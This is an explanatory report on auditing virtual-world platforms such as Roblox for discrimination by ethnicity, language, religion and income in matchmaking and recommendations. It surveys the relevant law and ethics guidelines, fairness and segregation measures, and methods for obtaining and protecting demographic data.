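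South Korea's science ministry published eight ethical principles for the metaverse in 2022, including fairness and inclusiveness. IEEE's standard 7003-2024, on algorithmic bias, deals most directly with engineering practice. Developers who follow it keep a "bias profile", a record of whom a system might affect, which risks of bias they found and what they did about them. IEEE also opened a project, P7016, to write a voluntary standard for the ethical design and operation of metaverse systems.

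| Document | Status | Main demand on discrimination | Who checks companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted by governments, not binding | Make all reasonable efforts to avoid discriminatory results | Nobody; governments report to UNESCO |
| Council of Europe and IEEE Standards Association | Experts' report, not official policy | Reduce bias in data and design for all languages and income levels | Nobody |
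| CNPEN | Advisory opinion | Reject bias and let users limit personalisation | Nobody |
| South Korean principles | Voluntary government guidance | Act fairly and include everyone | Nobody |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Voluntary technical standard | Identify, record and reduce unwanted bias | An assessor, if the company seeks certification |

None of these documents specifies how large a difference between groups is acceptable. A company could follow the IEEE standard closely, record that Turkish speakers get slower servers, and decide to accept the difference. The record would still let an auditor see that the company knew and what reasons it gave.

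### How a neutral rule can be justified

European and British law allow a rule that burdens one group more than others if the rule can be justified. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 requires a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary". Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Under both laws, the person complaining first presents facts that suggest discrimination, and the company must then justify the rule.

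Roblox's Language signal shows how the test might work. An auditor would first have to show a disadvantage, such as the delay of up to 47 milliseconds that the default weights allow. Helping players talk is clearly a legitimate aim. Whether the signal is suitable depends on how well a menu setting reveals which languages someone speaks. A court would then ask whether a less burdensome rule could achieve this aim, such as letting players switch the signal off or lowering its weight in games where nobody needs to talk. Finally, it would weigh the benefit against the burden. The signal would be easier to justify in games that depend on conversation.

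Saving money is a weaker justification. In employment cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that an employer can't justify indirect discrimination solely by arguing that avoiding it would cost more. If a spending signal disadvantaged an ethnic minority, a platform would do better to show that the signal helps people find good games than to point to its revenue.

Two rulings of the same court show how far the directive reaches. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian power company hung electricity meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to stop tampering, while customers elsewhere could read theirs at eye level. The court doubted that treating a whole neighbourhood this way was proportionate. It also held that the directive could protect a shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma, because she suffered the same treatment. A builder who blocked a whole district's internet addresses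 because of a few cheats would face similar questions.

In *Jyske Finans* (2017), by contrast, a Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU and its close partners. The court found no ethnic discrimination. Country of birth alone doesn't establish ethnic origin, and a rule must disadvantage a particular ethnic group, whereas this one applied to everyone born outside those countries. An auditor should therefore report results separately for each ethnic group, such as Turkish or Kurdish players, because a finding about "users of minority languages" in general might not establish ethnic discrimination.

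### European law on platforms and data

The Racial Equality Directive covers goods and services available to the public, which should include a commercial virtual world. It protects ethnic origin but not religion or income, and it covers language only where a language rule disadvantages an ethnic group. EU law protects religion at work but not in shops or games. A 2008 proposal would have extended that protection to goods and services, but it needs every government's agreement and has never become law. Member states can go further. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act covers religion in everyday mass transactions, so Elif has more protection in Berlin than EU law alone would give her. The Act exempts relationships of particular closeness or trust, which leaves room for private choice, as the American roommate ruling does.

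The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, also requires them to explain in their terms the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count more than others. Small companies are exempt. Roblox's home page is plainly a recommender. Matchmaking is less clearly one, because the act defines a recommender by the information it suggests or ranks on screen, and matchmaking picks a server without showing the player the options.

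Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further obligations. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that Roblox had passed this threshold (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). A summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, gives the figure as 46.6 million. Roblox was the first game to be designated, according to Kleffmann (2026) in *European Commission Designates Roblox as Very Large Online Platform (DSA)*, and the Commission designated no other virtual world with it. The stricter rules may also apply to parts of Horizon Worlds, because visitors arrive through Facebook and Instagram, which were already designated.

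Roblox has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce the risks that its algorithms pose to fundamental rights, and undergo independent audits. The duty clearly includes matchmaking, because it covers all algorithmic systems. The act refers to the non-discrimination article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which lists ethnic origin, language, religion and "property". Roblox must therefore consider all four traits that matter to Elif, including those that the equality directives leave out. The act requires the company to look for unequal effects and respond reasonably, but it doesn't make every such effect unlawful.

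Very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data. This version, which resembles CNPEN's uniform option, would stop the platform from inferring Elif's income to choose what her home page shows. But it might not help her, because a list that ranks worlds by total visitors also uses no profile and would put nearly everything in Turkish or Kurdish far down the page.

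Data protection law limits what a platform may infer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids companies from processing data that reveal ethnic origin or religious beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Language and income aren't on its list of sensitive data, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even when they reveal a listed trait only indirectly. Using Elif's language setting to choose a menu is probably ordinary processing, but using it to predict that she is Turkish or Muslim is processing sensitive data. CNPEN considers even explicit consent weak protection, since people may agree to almost anything to keep an immersive experience going. It proposes studying a ban on the riskiest uses of physiological and behavioural data.

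The AI Act offers limited protection against discrimination in virtual worlds. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include game matchmaking or home pages, but since February 2025 it has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race or religion. A VRChat world that inferred a visitor's race from head and hand movements could fall under this ban if those movements count as biometric data. The act also bans AI that exploits someone's economic situation to distort their behaviour in a seriously harmful way. That ban might cover a system that pushed poor children into ruinous purchases, but not one that only ranked their favourite worlds lower.

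### Britain's Equality Act

The Equality Act covers services to the public whether or not people pay for them, so it applies to free games. It protects religion or belief, and race, which includes nationality and ethnic or national origins. It protects language only through race, and it does not protect income. The act's separate duty to consider poverty applies only to public bodies in some parts of the country.

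British law is unusually helpful to anyone testing an algorithm they can't inspect. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody could say why. The Supreme Court held that they didn't have to explain the difference. They had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered the same disadvantage. A claimant in Elif's position could likewise rely on statistics about servers without identifying which signal caused the difference.

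Since 2024 the act has also expressly protected people outside a group who suffer the same disadvantage as its members, much as in *CHEZ*. A German friend of Elif's who keeps her phone in Turkish to practise and gets the same slow servers might also have a claim.

### American law and the retreat from disparate impact

Title II of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion or national origin in public accommodations (businesses open to everyone), including hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment. In *Noah v. AOL* (2003), a Muslim user sued the internet company AOL over anti-Muslim abuse in its chat rooms. A federal court in Virginia dismissed the case, partly because it held that a chat room isn't a physical place. In *Stern v. Sony*, courts also rejected a claim that Sony had to make its games accessible to a player with impaired vision. That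 case concerned disability law, but it suggests how a claim about a virtual world might fare.

Section 1981, an older statute, avoids the question of place because it guarantees an equal right to make contracts regardless of race, and joining Roblox means accepting a contract. But claimants must prove that the discrimination was intentional and that they would have been treated better if they were of another race. This is very hard to prove when a formula uses only language and friendships.

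State law reaches further. California, where Roblox has its headquarters, prohibits discrimination by all kinds of businesses under its Unruh Act, and courts apply the act to online companies. The act protects primary language, so a player in California could argue that the Language signal sorts people directly by a protected trait rather than through a proxy. That argument is untested, and Roblox could reply that a menu setting isn't a primary language and that matching improves the service. It is settled that the act allows businesses to distinguish by income, since the state's Supreme Court held in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991) that a landlord could require a minimum income.

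In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the California Court of Appeal revived a discrimination claim under the Unruh Act that a trial court had dismissed. Samantha Liapes, then 48, alleged that Facebook had kept insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. The act requires intentional discrimination, so a neutral rule with unequal effects would not have been enough, but Facebook's tools allegedly used age and sex openly to decide who saw an advertisement. The appeal court ruled only that the allegations could support a claim and did not find that Facebook had discriminated. The state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Outten & Golden's *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook*.

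The legal scholar Eric Goldman objects that the reasoning could make much ordinary ad targeting unlawful (Goldman, *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*). His fear has not fully come true. In a later case, a 37-year-old man sued a university whose Facebook advertisements targeted women aged 18 to 24, and lost (Goldman, 2025, *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn't Get Wanted (?) Ads*). The same worry applies to recommendations, because a platform might hesitate to show Turkish-language worlds to people who want them if every use of a protected trait were suspect.

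The case closest to a dispute over recommendations is *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia. A civil rights group alleges that Meta's software shows advertisements for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and those for public colleges disproportionately to white users. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, but no court has yet found that the software discriminates. Local law defines a public accommodation to include businesses with no physical location, even if they charge nothing, which would seem to fit a free virtual world. The law also has a clause on practices with discriminatory effects. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* presents the decision as a model for other states, although its writer used to work for the organisation leading the case.

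Platforms often invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post, but it protects them less when they do the sorting themselves. In an earlier 2008 ruling in the roommate case, the Ninth Circuit held that the website had immunity for users' free-form comments but not for requiring users to answer questions about protected traits and matching them by their answers. Roblox similarly produces its own scores, although a builder's custom signal would make it harder to say who did the sorting.

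Meanwhile, the federal government has turned against disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to stop using it as far as the law allows, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. This changes little for Roblox, since federal law already offered its players few such claims, but it matters more for a public university that teaches in a virtual world. States can still recognise disparate impact claims, and New Jersey adopted detailed rules on them that same December, covering public accommodations as well as jobs and housing.

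### Which law protects which trait

The last column shows whether a law reaches neutral rules with unequal effects.

| Law | Ethnicity | Language | Religion | Income | Neutral rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Racial Equality Directive | Yes | Through ethnicity | No | No | Yes, unless justified |
| German General Equal Treatment Act | Yes | Through ethnicity | Yes | No | Yes, unless justified |
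| Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes | As "property" | Company must assess and reduce the risk |
| GDPR, sensitive data | Yes | If it reveals ethnicity | Yes | No | Controls data, not outcomes |
| AI Act, biometric ban | Race | No | Yes | No | No |
| British Equality Act | Yes | Through race | Yes | No | Yes, unless justified |
| US Title II | Yes | Through national origin | Yes | No | Unsettled |
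| US Section 1981 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| California's Unruh Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| District of Columbia Human Rights Act | Yes | Through national origin | Yes | Source only | Yes |

"Source only" means that a business in the District may not reject someone for living on benefits, but may charge a price they can't afford.

### The person and the avatar

All these laws protect the person behind the avatar. Suppose a builder's script turns away every avatar in a headscarf to keep Muslims out. A Muslim player the script refuses has a straightforward claim of religious discrimination in Britain. A player who wears the scarf as a costume probably has one too, because British law also covers people wrongly believed to have a protected trait. California and the District of Columbia also protect perceived traits. If the builder instead banned all headwear because hats hide players'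 faces, the rule would be neutral, and a British court would apply the justification test.

The harder case is when a builder excludes a player with a dark-skinned avatar, knowing the player is white, because other visitors dislike such avatars. Nobody has mistaken the player for Black, but excluding them still plainly shows contempt for Black people. British and EU law can cover treatment based on someone else's race, but no court seems to have applied this to an avatar's skin colour.

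CNPEN places the avatar between two legal categories, an object that someone owns and an extension of the person. If an avatar closely resembles its user, it may count as personal data, and rules on privacy and a person's image may apply. The Council of Europe and IEEE report cautions against treating realistic digital humans as legal persons, because that could lead to human rights for AI agents. An auditor doesn't need avatars to have rights, because people experience what happens to their avatars, and a platform may treat avatars according to how they look.

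### Whether virtual worlds need their own rules

One school of thought is that virtual worlds should largely govern themselves. *The governance gap* cites legal scholarship from 2004 that described them as separate jurisdictions with their own norms, and points to the reputation systems and community tribunals that players built. Such institutions can handle an insult or a theft better than a distant court. They are much less suited to discrimination by algorithm, because players can't see how the platform has classified them, and a tribunal drawn from the majority may share the majority's prejudices.

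Others argue that the existing rules fit virtual worlds badly. Jang and Ananny (2026) compared the conduct rules of Horizon Worlds, VRChat, Roblox and Zepeto with Meta's rules for social media and found them very similar, with some additions for immersive harm. They call for rules suited to interaction through bodies. Their argument is persuasive for harassment, since an avatar, unlike a post, can corner someone. It is weaker for ranking formulas, which work much the same in a virtual world as in a video app.

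Mamer and Freyberg-Inan (2026) make a broader criticism, arguing that European competition law and regulation may be unable to contain inequality in a metaverse where a few corporations control connected worlds. Their argument depends on people moving freely between those worlds. At present, Elif can't take her Roblox avatar and friends to VRChat, and European regulators can still deal with each company separately.

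The experts behind the Council of Europe and IEEE report disagreed on whether to enforce current law or write new rules. South Korea has had a special law to promote its virtual-world industry since 2024, while the EU has applied its general platform law to Roblox. On discrimination, the EU's approach looks sounder. The worst gaps in current law, such as the lack of protection for religion in EU services law, would be just as harmful in a taxi app, which a law limited to the metaverse wouldn't cover. Matchmaking is the main exception, because transparency rules written for lists on a screen may not cover it. Lawmakers could extend those rules to any system that chooses who people interact with, including dating apps and games, without having to agree on a definition of the metaverse.

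## Choosing a measure and obtaining data on ethnicity, language, religion and income

To show that a rule puts a group at a disadvantage, an auditor needs a measure of how well the system serves people and a way to find out who belongs to the group. But two sensible measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same servers, and platforms seldom record ethnicity, religion or income.

### A measure for each kind of decision

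An age check, a home page and a matchmaking system fail people in different ways, so no single measure suits all of them. For the first three rows of the table, the auditor calculates the figure for each group and takes the difference. The dissimilarity index in the last row already compares two groups.

| Decision | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating age, flagging abuse | Error rate | Errors of one kind in the group ÷ members of the group who could have suffered that error |
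| Recommending worlds | Exposure | Sum of 1/log₂(rank + 1) over every appearance of the group's worlds ÷ number of those worlds |
| Choosing a server | Match quality | Mean or percentile, over the group's visits, of delay, waiting time or share of players one can talk to |
| Choosing a server | Separation | D = ½ Σ \|aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B\| |

The difficulty with error rates is choosing whom to divide by. The professional network LinkedIn measures its algorithms by race, and *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) gives its formulas. LinkedIn's "false positive rate" divides false alarms by everyone in the group, whereas the usual definition divides only by the people who could have been wrongly flagged. Suppose a system wrongly flags 5% of adults as children in each of two groups. If children make up half of one group and a tenth of the other,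 LinkedIn's version gives 2.5% and 4.5%, and the gap comes entirely from the groups' ages. LinkedIn's version is a reasonable measure of the total burden on a group, but a poor measure of how accurately the system judges adults.

The exposure formula assumes that people mostly notice the top of a list. First place counts as 1, second as 0.63, third as 0.5 and fourth as 0.43, so a Turkish-language world that always comes fourth gets 43% of the exposure of one that always comes first. A platform that logs what appeared on screen should use those logs instead of the formula.

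Equal exposure is a doubtful target if players like some worlds much less than others. LinkedIn's "listwise outcome test" avoids this problem by comparing neighbours in a ranking. Applied to a home page, it would examine every case where a German-language world appeared directly above a Turkish-language one. If players liked the lower world more on average, the ranking undervalued the Turkish-language worlds.

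Exposure matters to builders, whereas players like Elif need a list as good as other people's. LinkedIn scores a list by dividing its value, weighted by rank as above, by the value the same items would have in the best possible order. If Elif would enjoy only one of three worlds and it comes third, her list scores 0.5. The score covers only items that reached the ranking stage, so a perfectly ordered list would score 1 even if the system had already dropped every Turkish-language world.

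Roblox already has much of the data on match quality. Its *Matchmaking analytics* documentation describes charts that show builders the delay on the chosen server and the share of players there with the newcomer's language. The charts give each as an average, a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. The documentation lists no breakdown by group of players, and without one the average mostly describes the majority. If 95% of players land on servers where 90% share their language, and the other 5% on servers where 10% do, the average is still 86%.

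In games with queues, average waiting times can also mislead because they usually leave out players who gave up. If Turkish speakers wait longest and give up most often, their recorded average may look normal.

### Measuring separation across servers

In the formula for D, aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of players from groups A and B on server i, and A and B are the groups' totals. D is 0 when every server has the same mix and 1 when no server has players from both groups.

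Take two servers of ten. One has eight players from group A and two from group B, and the other has the reverse. Each group has ten players in total, so

D = ½ (|8/10 − 2/10| + |2/10 − 8/10|) = ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6

Six of the ten players in group A would have to change servers to even out the mix, or three from each group could swap places. In the earlier example of two half-full servers that filled up, D rose from 0.2 to 0.6.

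Small servers can produce a positive D by chance. If a computer randomly shuffles these 20 players into two servers of ten, D averages about 0.17 and reaches 0.6 or more in only about 2% of shuffles. So a D of 0.6 is probably not due to chance, but 0.2 could easily be. Allen, Burgess and colleagues point out in *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation* that the effect is stronger for small minorities. If 5% of players belong to a group and servers hold 20, random placement alone gives a D of about 0.38, so that figure would not be evidence of segregation.

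*On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units* (Carrington and Troske, 1997) modifies such indexes to measure how far placement is from random. In its usual form, the correction is (D − D\*)/(1 − D\*), where D\* is the average value of D under random placement. With this correction, the two servers above score about 0.52.

The auditor still has to decide which players to shuffle with one another. If Turkish players in Berlin log in after school and Brazilian players log in hours later, shuffling across the whole day would count that difference in timing as separation, so the shuffle should stay within one game and one hour. Friends who arrived together should move as a block, because otherwise their choice to play together would count as an effect of the algorithm. It is harder to decide whether to shuffle only within one region, because doing so treats any separation that results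 from distance as acceptable.

*An Empirical Study on Team Formation in Online Games* (2017) compared the nationalities in players' squads with those in squads filled at random. Small squads were more often all from one country than large ones, but this would also happen if squads were filled at random. With two equally common nationalities, a random squad of two has a single nationality half the time, and a squad of five only once in 16. Servers also drew players mainly from nearby countries, so some of the apparent preference for compatriots may be due to geography.

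D'Haultfœuille, Girard and Rathelot (2021) provide three ready-made statistical corrections in their *segregsmall* software, assuming that individuals join units independently of one another. They warn that this assumption may fail when people arrive in sequence and the existing mix influences where they go, which is how Roblox fills servers. The software can test the assumption.

D compares only two groups. With Turkish, Kurdish and German speakers, an auditor could calculate it for each pair, but the average of the three results would have no clear meaning. *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (2025) instead measures how far each server's mix of groups differs from the overall mix, and averages this over servers in proportion to their populations. The result is the mutual information between server and group, a standard measure of how much you can learn about a player's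 group from knowing their server. In the two-server example it is 0.28 bits, where 1 bit would mean complete separation.

When Roblox launched chat translation, it said that about one in three chat messages in its games needed translating because people on the same server spoke different languages (Roblox, 2024). This is the closest thing to a public figure on language mixing in Roblox servers, and it shows that they were not completely separated by language. But Roblox didn't say what the share would be if players were placed at random, and it has since changed its matchmaking, so the figure can't be used to measure how much the algorithm separates people now.

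### When two good measures disagree

Matching players by language can make conversation easier but also increase separation. Suppose groups A and B speak different languages and nobody is bilingual. If each of two servers has five players from each group, D is 0 and every player can talk to four of the nine others on their server, or 44%. If matching puts eight players from A and two from B on one server, and the reverse on the other, players can talk to 64% of the others on their server on average, but D rises to 0.6.

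That average does not show that the two members of group A who ended up on the other server can now talk to only one person each. If the auditor instead counts players who can talk to at least three others, the even split scores 100% and the matched one 80%. Mixing therefore does better on the average but worse on this count.

In a casual game, a minimum standard, such as three people to talk to, fits better than an average because a fifth or sixth person adds little. The auditor can then prefer the least separated configuration that meets the standard. An average is easier to justify in a game that needs ten players to coordinate.

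Some conflicts between measures of error are mathematically unavoidable. Suppose a system flags accounts that seem to belong to children under 13. It examines 1,000 Turkish-speaking players, of whom 200 are under 13, and 1,000 German-speaking players, of whom 100 are. In both groups, it finds 80% of the children, and 80% of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 200 Turkish speakers, 40 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 800 older players. It flags 100 German speakers, 20 of them wrongly, which is 2.2% of the 900 older players. An older Turkish speaker is thus more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the other two rates are the same for both groups.

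Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the true share of children in a group, v the share of flags that are correct and m the share of children the system misses. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags a non-child or never finds a child.

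Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a system estimates the probability that each player is a child, its scores are calibrated when they match the actual proportions in each group. For example, about 70% of the players in each group who get a score of 70% should be children. Calibrated scores can't also have the same average for children in both groups and the same average for older players in both groups, unless the groups contain equal shares of children or the system predicts perfectly.

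These results don't apply to delay, exposure or separation, and they don't justify every gap in error rates. In the example, the difference in ages explains a ratio of 2.25 between the false positive rates, so a company with a ratio of 5 would need another explanation. An auditor can also remove the conflict by testing a face check on samples with the same ages in each group.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

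| Source of data | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | How people describe themselves | Few answer, and they may not be typical |
| Survey of a random sample | The same, and household income | Refusals; children may not know the answers |
| Surname and location | Probability of belonging to an ethnic group | Needs real names and good population tables |
| First name and photo | How others perceive someone's race | Needs real photos |
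| Language setting | Preferred menu language | Misses many bilingual people |
| Device and spending | Equipment and purchases | Weak guide to a household's income |

Asking people is the most respectful method, but it often produces the least complete data. About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have answered its voluntary questions on race and ethnicity. LinkedIn tried to correct statistically for differences between members who answer and those who don't. Its estimates got the direction of differences between groups right, but were not reliable about their size. A survey of a few thousand randomly chosen players can do better if enough of them reply. It also shows how accurate cheaper sources are, such as phone language settings, by measuring what share of Turkish speakers keep their phones in Turkish.

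To cover everyone else, LinkedIn estimates probabilities from surnames and locations. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 60% to group B, and that 2% of group A but only 0.5% of group B live in a certain postcode. For someone with that surname in that postcode, the probability of belonging to group A is

0.4 × 0.02 / (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.005) = 0.73

The method assumes that, within each group, surname and location are unrelated, which Osoba and colleagues admit is probably false. LinkedIn checked the estimates against its members' own answers. Adding first names made no meaningful difference, and leaving out location made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

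Little of this would apply to Elif. LinkedIn's tables come from the 2010 US census and have no category for Turks or Kurds. People on LinkedIn use their real names because they want employers to find them, but players in virtual worlds often use invented names.

The language setting is the obvious measure to start with. Roblox uses it in matchmaking, and Meta's *Learn about matchmaking in Worlds* lists a child's chosen language and general location among the data the company uses by default. An auditor can compare delays by language setting without guessing anyone's ethnicity. However, a result for the Turkish setting describes the people who use that setting, not Turks as a group.

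Device and spending are imperfect stand-ins for income, although platforms have data on both for every account. If the auditor defines poor players as those who spend little and then tests whether a ranking based on spending favours worlds with richer players, the result will be yes whatever the players' actual incomes. A child may also have an old phone because the parents are strict rather than poor. Asking a sample of parents for a broad income band would be slower but much more informative.

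### Why religion is hardest, and what an avatar can't tell

Reference data on religion often doesn't exist. The US census, which makes it possible to estimate race from surnames, doesn't ask about religion. Names are also a better guide to ancestry than to belief. Someone called Elif might be a Sunni Muslim, an Alevi, a Christian or an atheist, so software that labels every Turkish name Muslim would just be measuring ethnicity again. Beliefs also change, and members of the same faith may differ in whether they pray, dress distinctively or avoid certain games.

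A wrong or leaked religious label can also be dangerous, for instance for a convert whose family doesn't know. Because of this danger and the legal limits on such data, a voluntary, anonymous survey is about the only defensible source. Many believers will decline to answer, so even a good survey may detect only large differences.

An avatar's appearance is a poor guide to the person's ethnicity or religion, because people play as robots and cats, change skin tone between visits, and wear whatever is free or fashionable. But appearance is the right data for studying how other players treat someone. If visitors block or expel dark-skinned avatars more often, they are reacting to the avatar's skin, whoever the player is. Matchmaking on Roblox doesn't use the avatar's appearance, so an audit of matchmaking should ignore it.

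### How Airbnb and LinkedIn protect the data

Airbnb, where guests ask hosts for a place to stay, made the same choice between identity and appearance. Its Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020, measures perceived race, because a host who discriminates reacts to what they see. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe the steps:

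1. Airbnb lists how many requests hosts accepted and rejected for each guest. It then blurs the figures until at least k guests share every combination, a property called k-anonymity. Two guests with one acceptance each, and one and two rejections, both become "1 accepted, 1.5 rejected". Airbnb deletes guests with very unusual records.
2. An outside partner receives first names and photos under random codes, in a file that Airbnb itself can no longer decrypt. People, not software, judge each guest's perceived race.
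3. Airbnb joins the judgements to the blurred figures. If all guests with identical figures have the same perceived race, it changes one label at random, so that nobody who recognises a guest's figures can be sure of the label.
4. Airbnb removes the codes and deletes the data after 30 days.

In simulations, blurring the data to achieve k-anonymity with k set to 5 or 10 raised the smallest effect an experiment could reliably detect by up to 20%. A larger sample can offset this loss of sensitivity. Airbnb rejected estimates based on surname and location as too inaccurate for this purpose.

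*Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) explains how Airbnb now checks how much information remains after blurring. One check correlates the original figures with the blurred ones. In a toy example with five guests, the correlation is 1 for acceptances and 0.58 for rejections, after the removal of one guest with 11 acceptances. Such a removal would matter in a virtual world, because the players with extreme delays are the ones an auditor most needs to see, and their records also stand out.

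Using this method, Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of booking attempts in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) puts the sample at 750,000 requests. By 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap had fallen from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. Airbnb partly credits its own changes, such as letting more guests book without a host's approval, but comparing two years can't separate their effect from that of other changes.

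The improvement looks smaller when failed bookings are counted instead of successful ones. Black guests' booking attempts failed 46% more often than white guests' in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and still failed 37% more often in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%). Success rates rose for everyone, which almost automatically narrows the gap in percentage points. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) was still at the top of the project's page in September 2026, so there seem to be no newer results.

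LinkedIn's system uses encryption to keep race probabilities, held by one team, separate from the algorithm's results, held by another. It first replaces about 5% of members' own answers with random ones, so no single answer is certain. Software then matches the two sets of data without revealing whose record is whose, adds up the encrypted results for each group, and decrypts only the totals.

LinkedIn reported low bias in both systems it tested, but its evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. To get enough data on a system that ranks members, it merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, so the average could hide a problem affecting only one of them. For a system that recommends items, it kept six groups and found that the uncertainty ranges around their scores overlapped. Two ranges can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically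 significant, and small groups have the widest ranges. Every group also scored below 80% of the figure for the full test data, probably because the measurement left out people abroad and in some US states.

A virtual world could use much the same encryption as LinkedIn, with language settings or survey answers in place of surnames. Airbnb's use of photo judgements has no obvious equivalent on a platform where profile pictures are cartoons.

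### What wrong labels do to the result

Errors in group labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, 20% of A and 10% of B get a bad match, and 80% of the labels in each group are correct. Of 1,000 players labelled A, 800 belong to A and have 160 bad matches, while 200 belong to B and have 20, which makes 180 in total, or 18%. Of 1,000 players labelled B, 800 belong to B and have 80 bad matches, while 200 belong to A and have 40, which makes 120, or 12%. The measured gap is 6 percentage points instead of 10.

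If the auditor knows the error rate, perhaps from a survey, they can calculate the true gap. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (a + b − 1), where a and b are the shares of correct labels among players labelled A and B. Here the multiplier is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the measured gap of 6 implies a true gap of 6 / 0.6 = 10. Dividing by 0.6 also increases the margin of error by two thirds.

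The measured gap shrinks far more when the minority is small. If A makes up 5% of players and the software still classifies 80% of each group correctly, only about 17% of the players it labels A belong to A. A true gap of 10 points then appears as 1.6 points.

LinkedIn's probabilities don't escape this problem. To find a group's average, LinkedIn counts each member in proportion to their probability of belonging:

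group average = Σ (probability × result) / Σ probability

Suppose half the players have names that imply an 80% probability of belonging to A, and the other half have names that imply 20%. With the same true rates as before, 18% of the first half and 12% of the second get bad matches. Weighting by these probabilities gives an average of 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 12 = 16.8% for A and 13.2% for B, a gap of only 3.6 points. Osoba and colleagues list bias of this kind among the known limits. An auditor could instead measure how the rate of bad matches rises with the probability of belonging to A. Here the rate rises by 6 points as the probability rises by 60 points, which implies the correct gap of 10 points.

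All these corrections assume that labelling errors are unrelated to outcomes among people who belong to the same group. That assumption can fail badly for language settings. In the earlier region, 400 of the 1,000 players from Turkish families use the Turkish setting, as do 45 of the 9,000 others. If matchmaking reacts to the setting, players who use it might get bad matches 35% of the time and everyone else 10%. The actual rate of bad matches for players from Turkish families would then be 20%, about 10 points above the rate for the others. An auditor who used the setting as a label for ethnicity would report a gap of 25 points, and correcting for wrong labels would increase it further.

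*Offline Biases in Online Platforms* (2018), a study of who stays with whom on Airbnb, used software to infer race from profile photos. The researchers tried three programs on 250 images, then repeated the analysis after changing some labels at random. Changing the labels is a sensible check and easy to copy, but it covers only random mistakes, not systematic ones such as misreading dark faces in bad light.

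### Combined traits and small samples

A system can treat Turkish players fairly on average, and owners of old phones fairly on average, and still fail Turkish players with old phones. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made this point about Black women in 1989, arguing that courts which looked at race and sex separately missed discrimination against people who combined the two. Suppose four equally large groups have these rates of bad matches:

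| | Old phone | New phone |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish setting | 20% | 10% |
| German setting | 10% | 20% |

Both languages average 15%, and so do both kinds of phone. A report on each trait separately would find nothing.

Combining traits leaves fewer players in each group, which makes estimates less precise. Of 10,000 players, 1,000 might come from Turkish families, 200 of those might also have old phones, and 50 of those 200 might be 13 to 15 years old, like Elif. If ten of the 50 get a bad match, the rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 31%. If the rate were also 20% among all 1,000 players from Turkish families, the interval would be about 17.5% to 22.5%.

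Testing every combination also creates false alarms. Five ethnic groups, four languages, four religions and three income bands make 240 combinations. Even if the system treated them all the same, about 12 would differ significantly at the usual 5% level. The auditor should therefore name a few combinations in advance and have a reason for each. An old phone combined with the Turkish setting is a good candidate, because old phones may cause crashes and the Turkish setting may connect users to distant servers.

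Merging small groups, as LinkedIn did, gives more precise estimates, but for a category that may mean little to the people in it. Statistical models that estimate each small group's result partly from data on similar groups are often a better compromise, though they pull the estimates for unusual groups towards the average. A privacy rule that sets a minimum group size of 100 would also remove Elif's group of 50 from the results. An auditor may learn more about a group that small by talking to some of its members and replaying their matches one at a time.

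## Testing from outside with matched accounts and avatars

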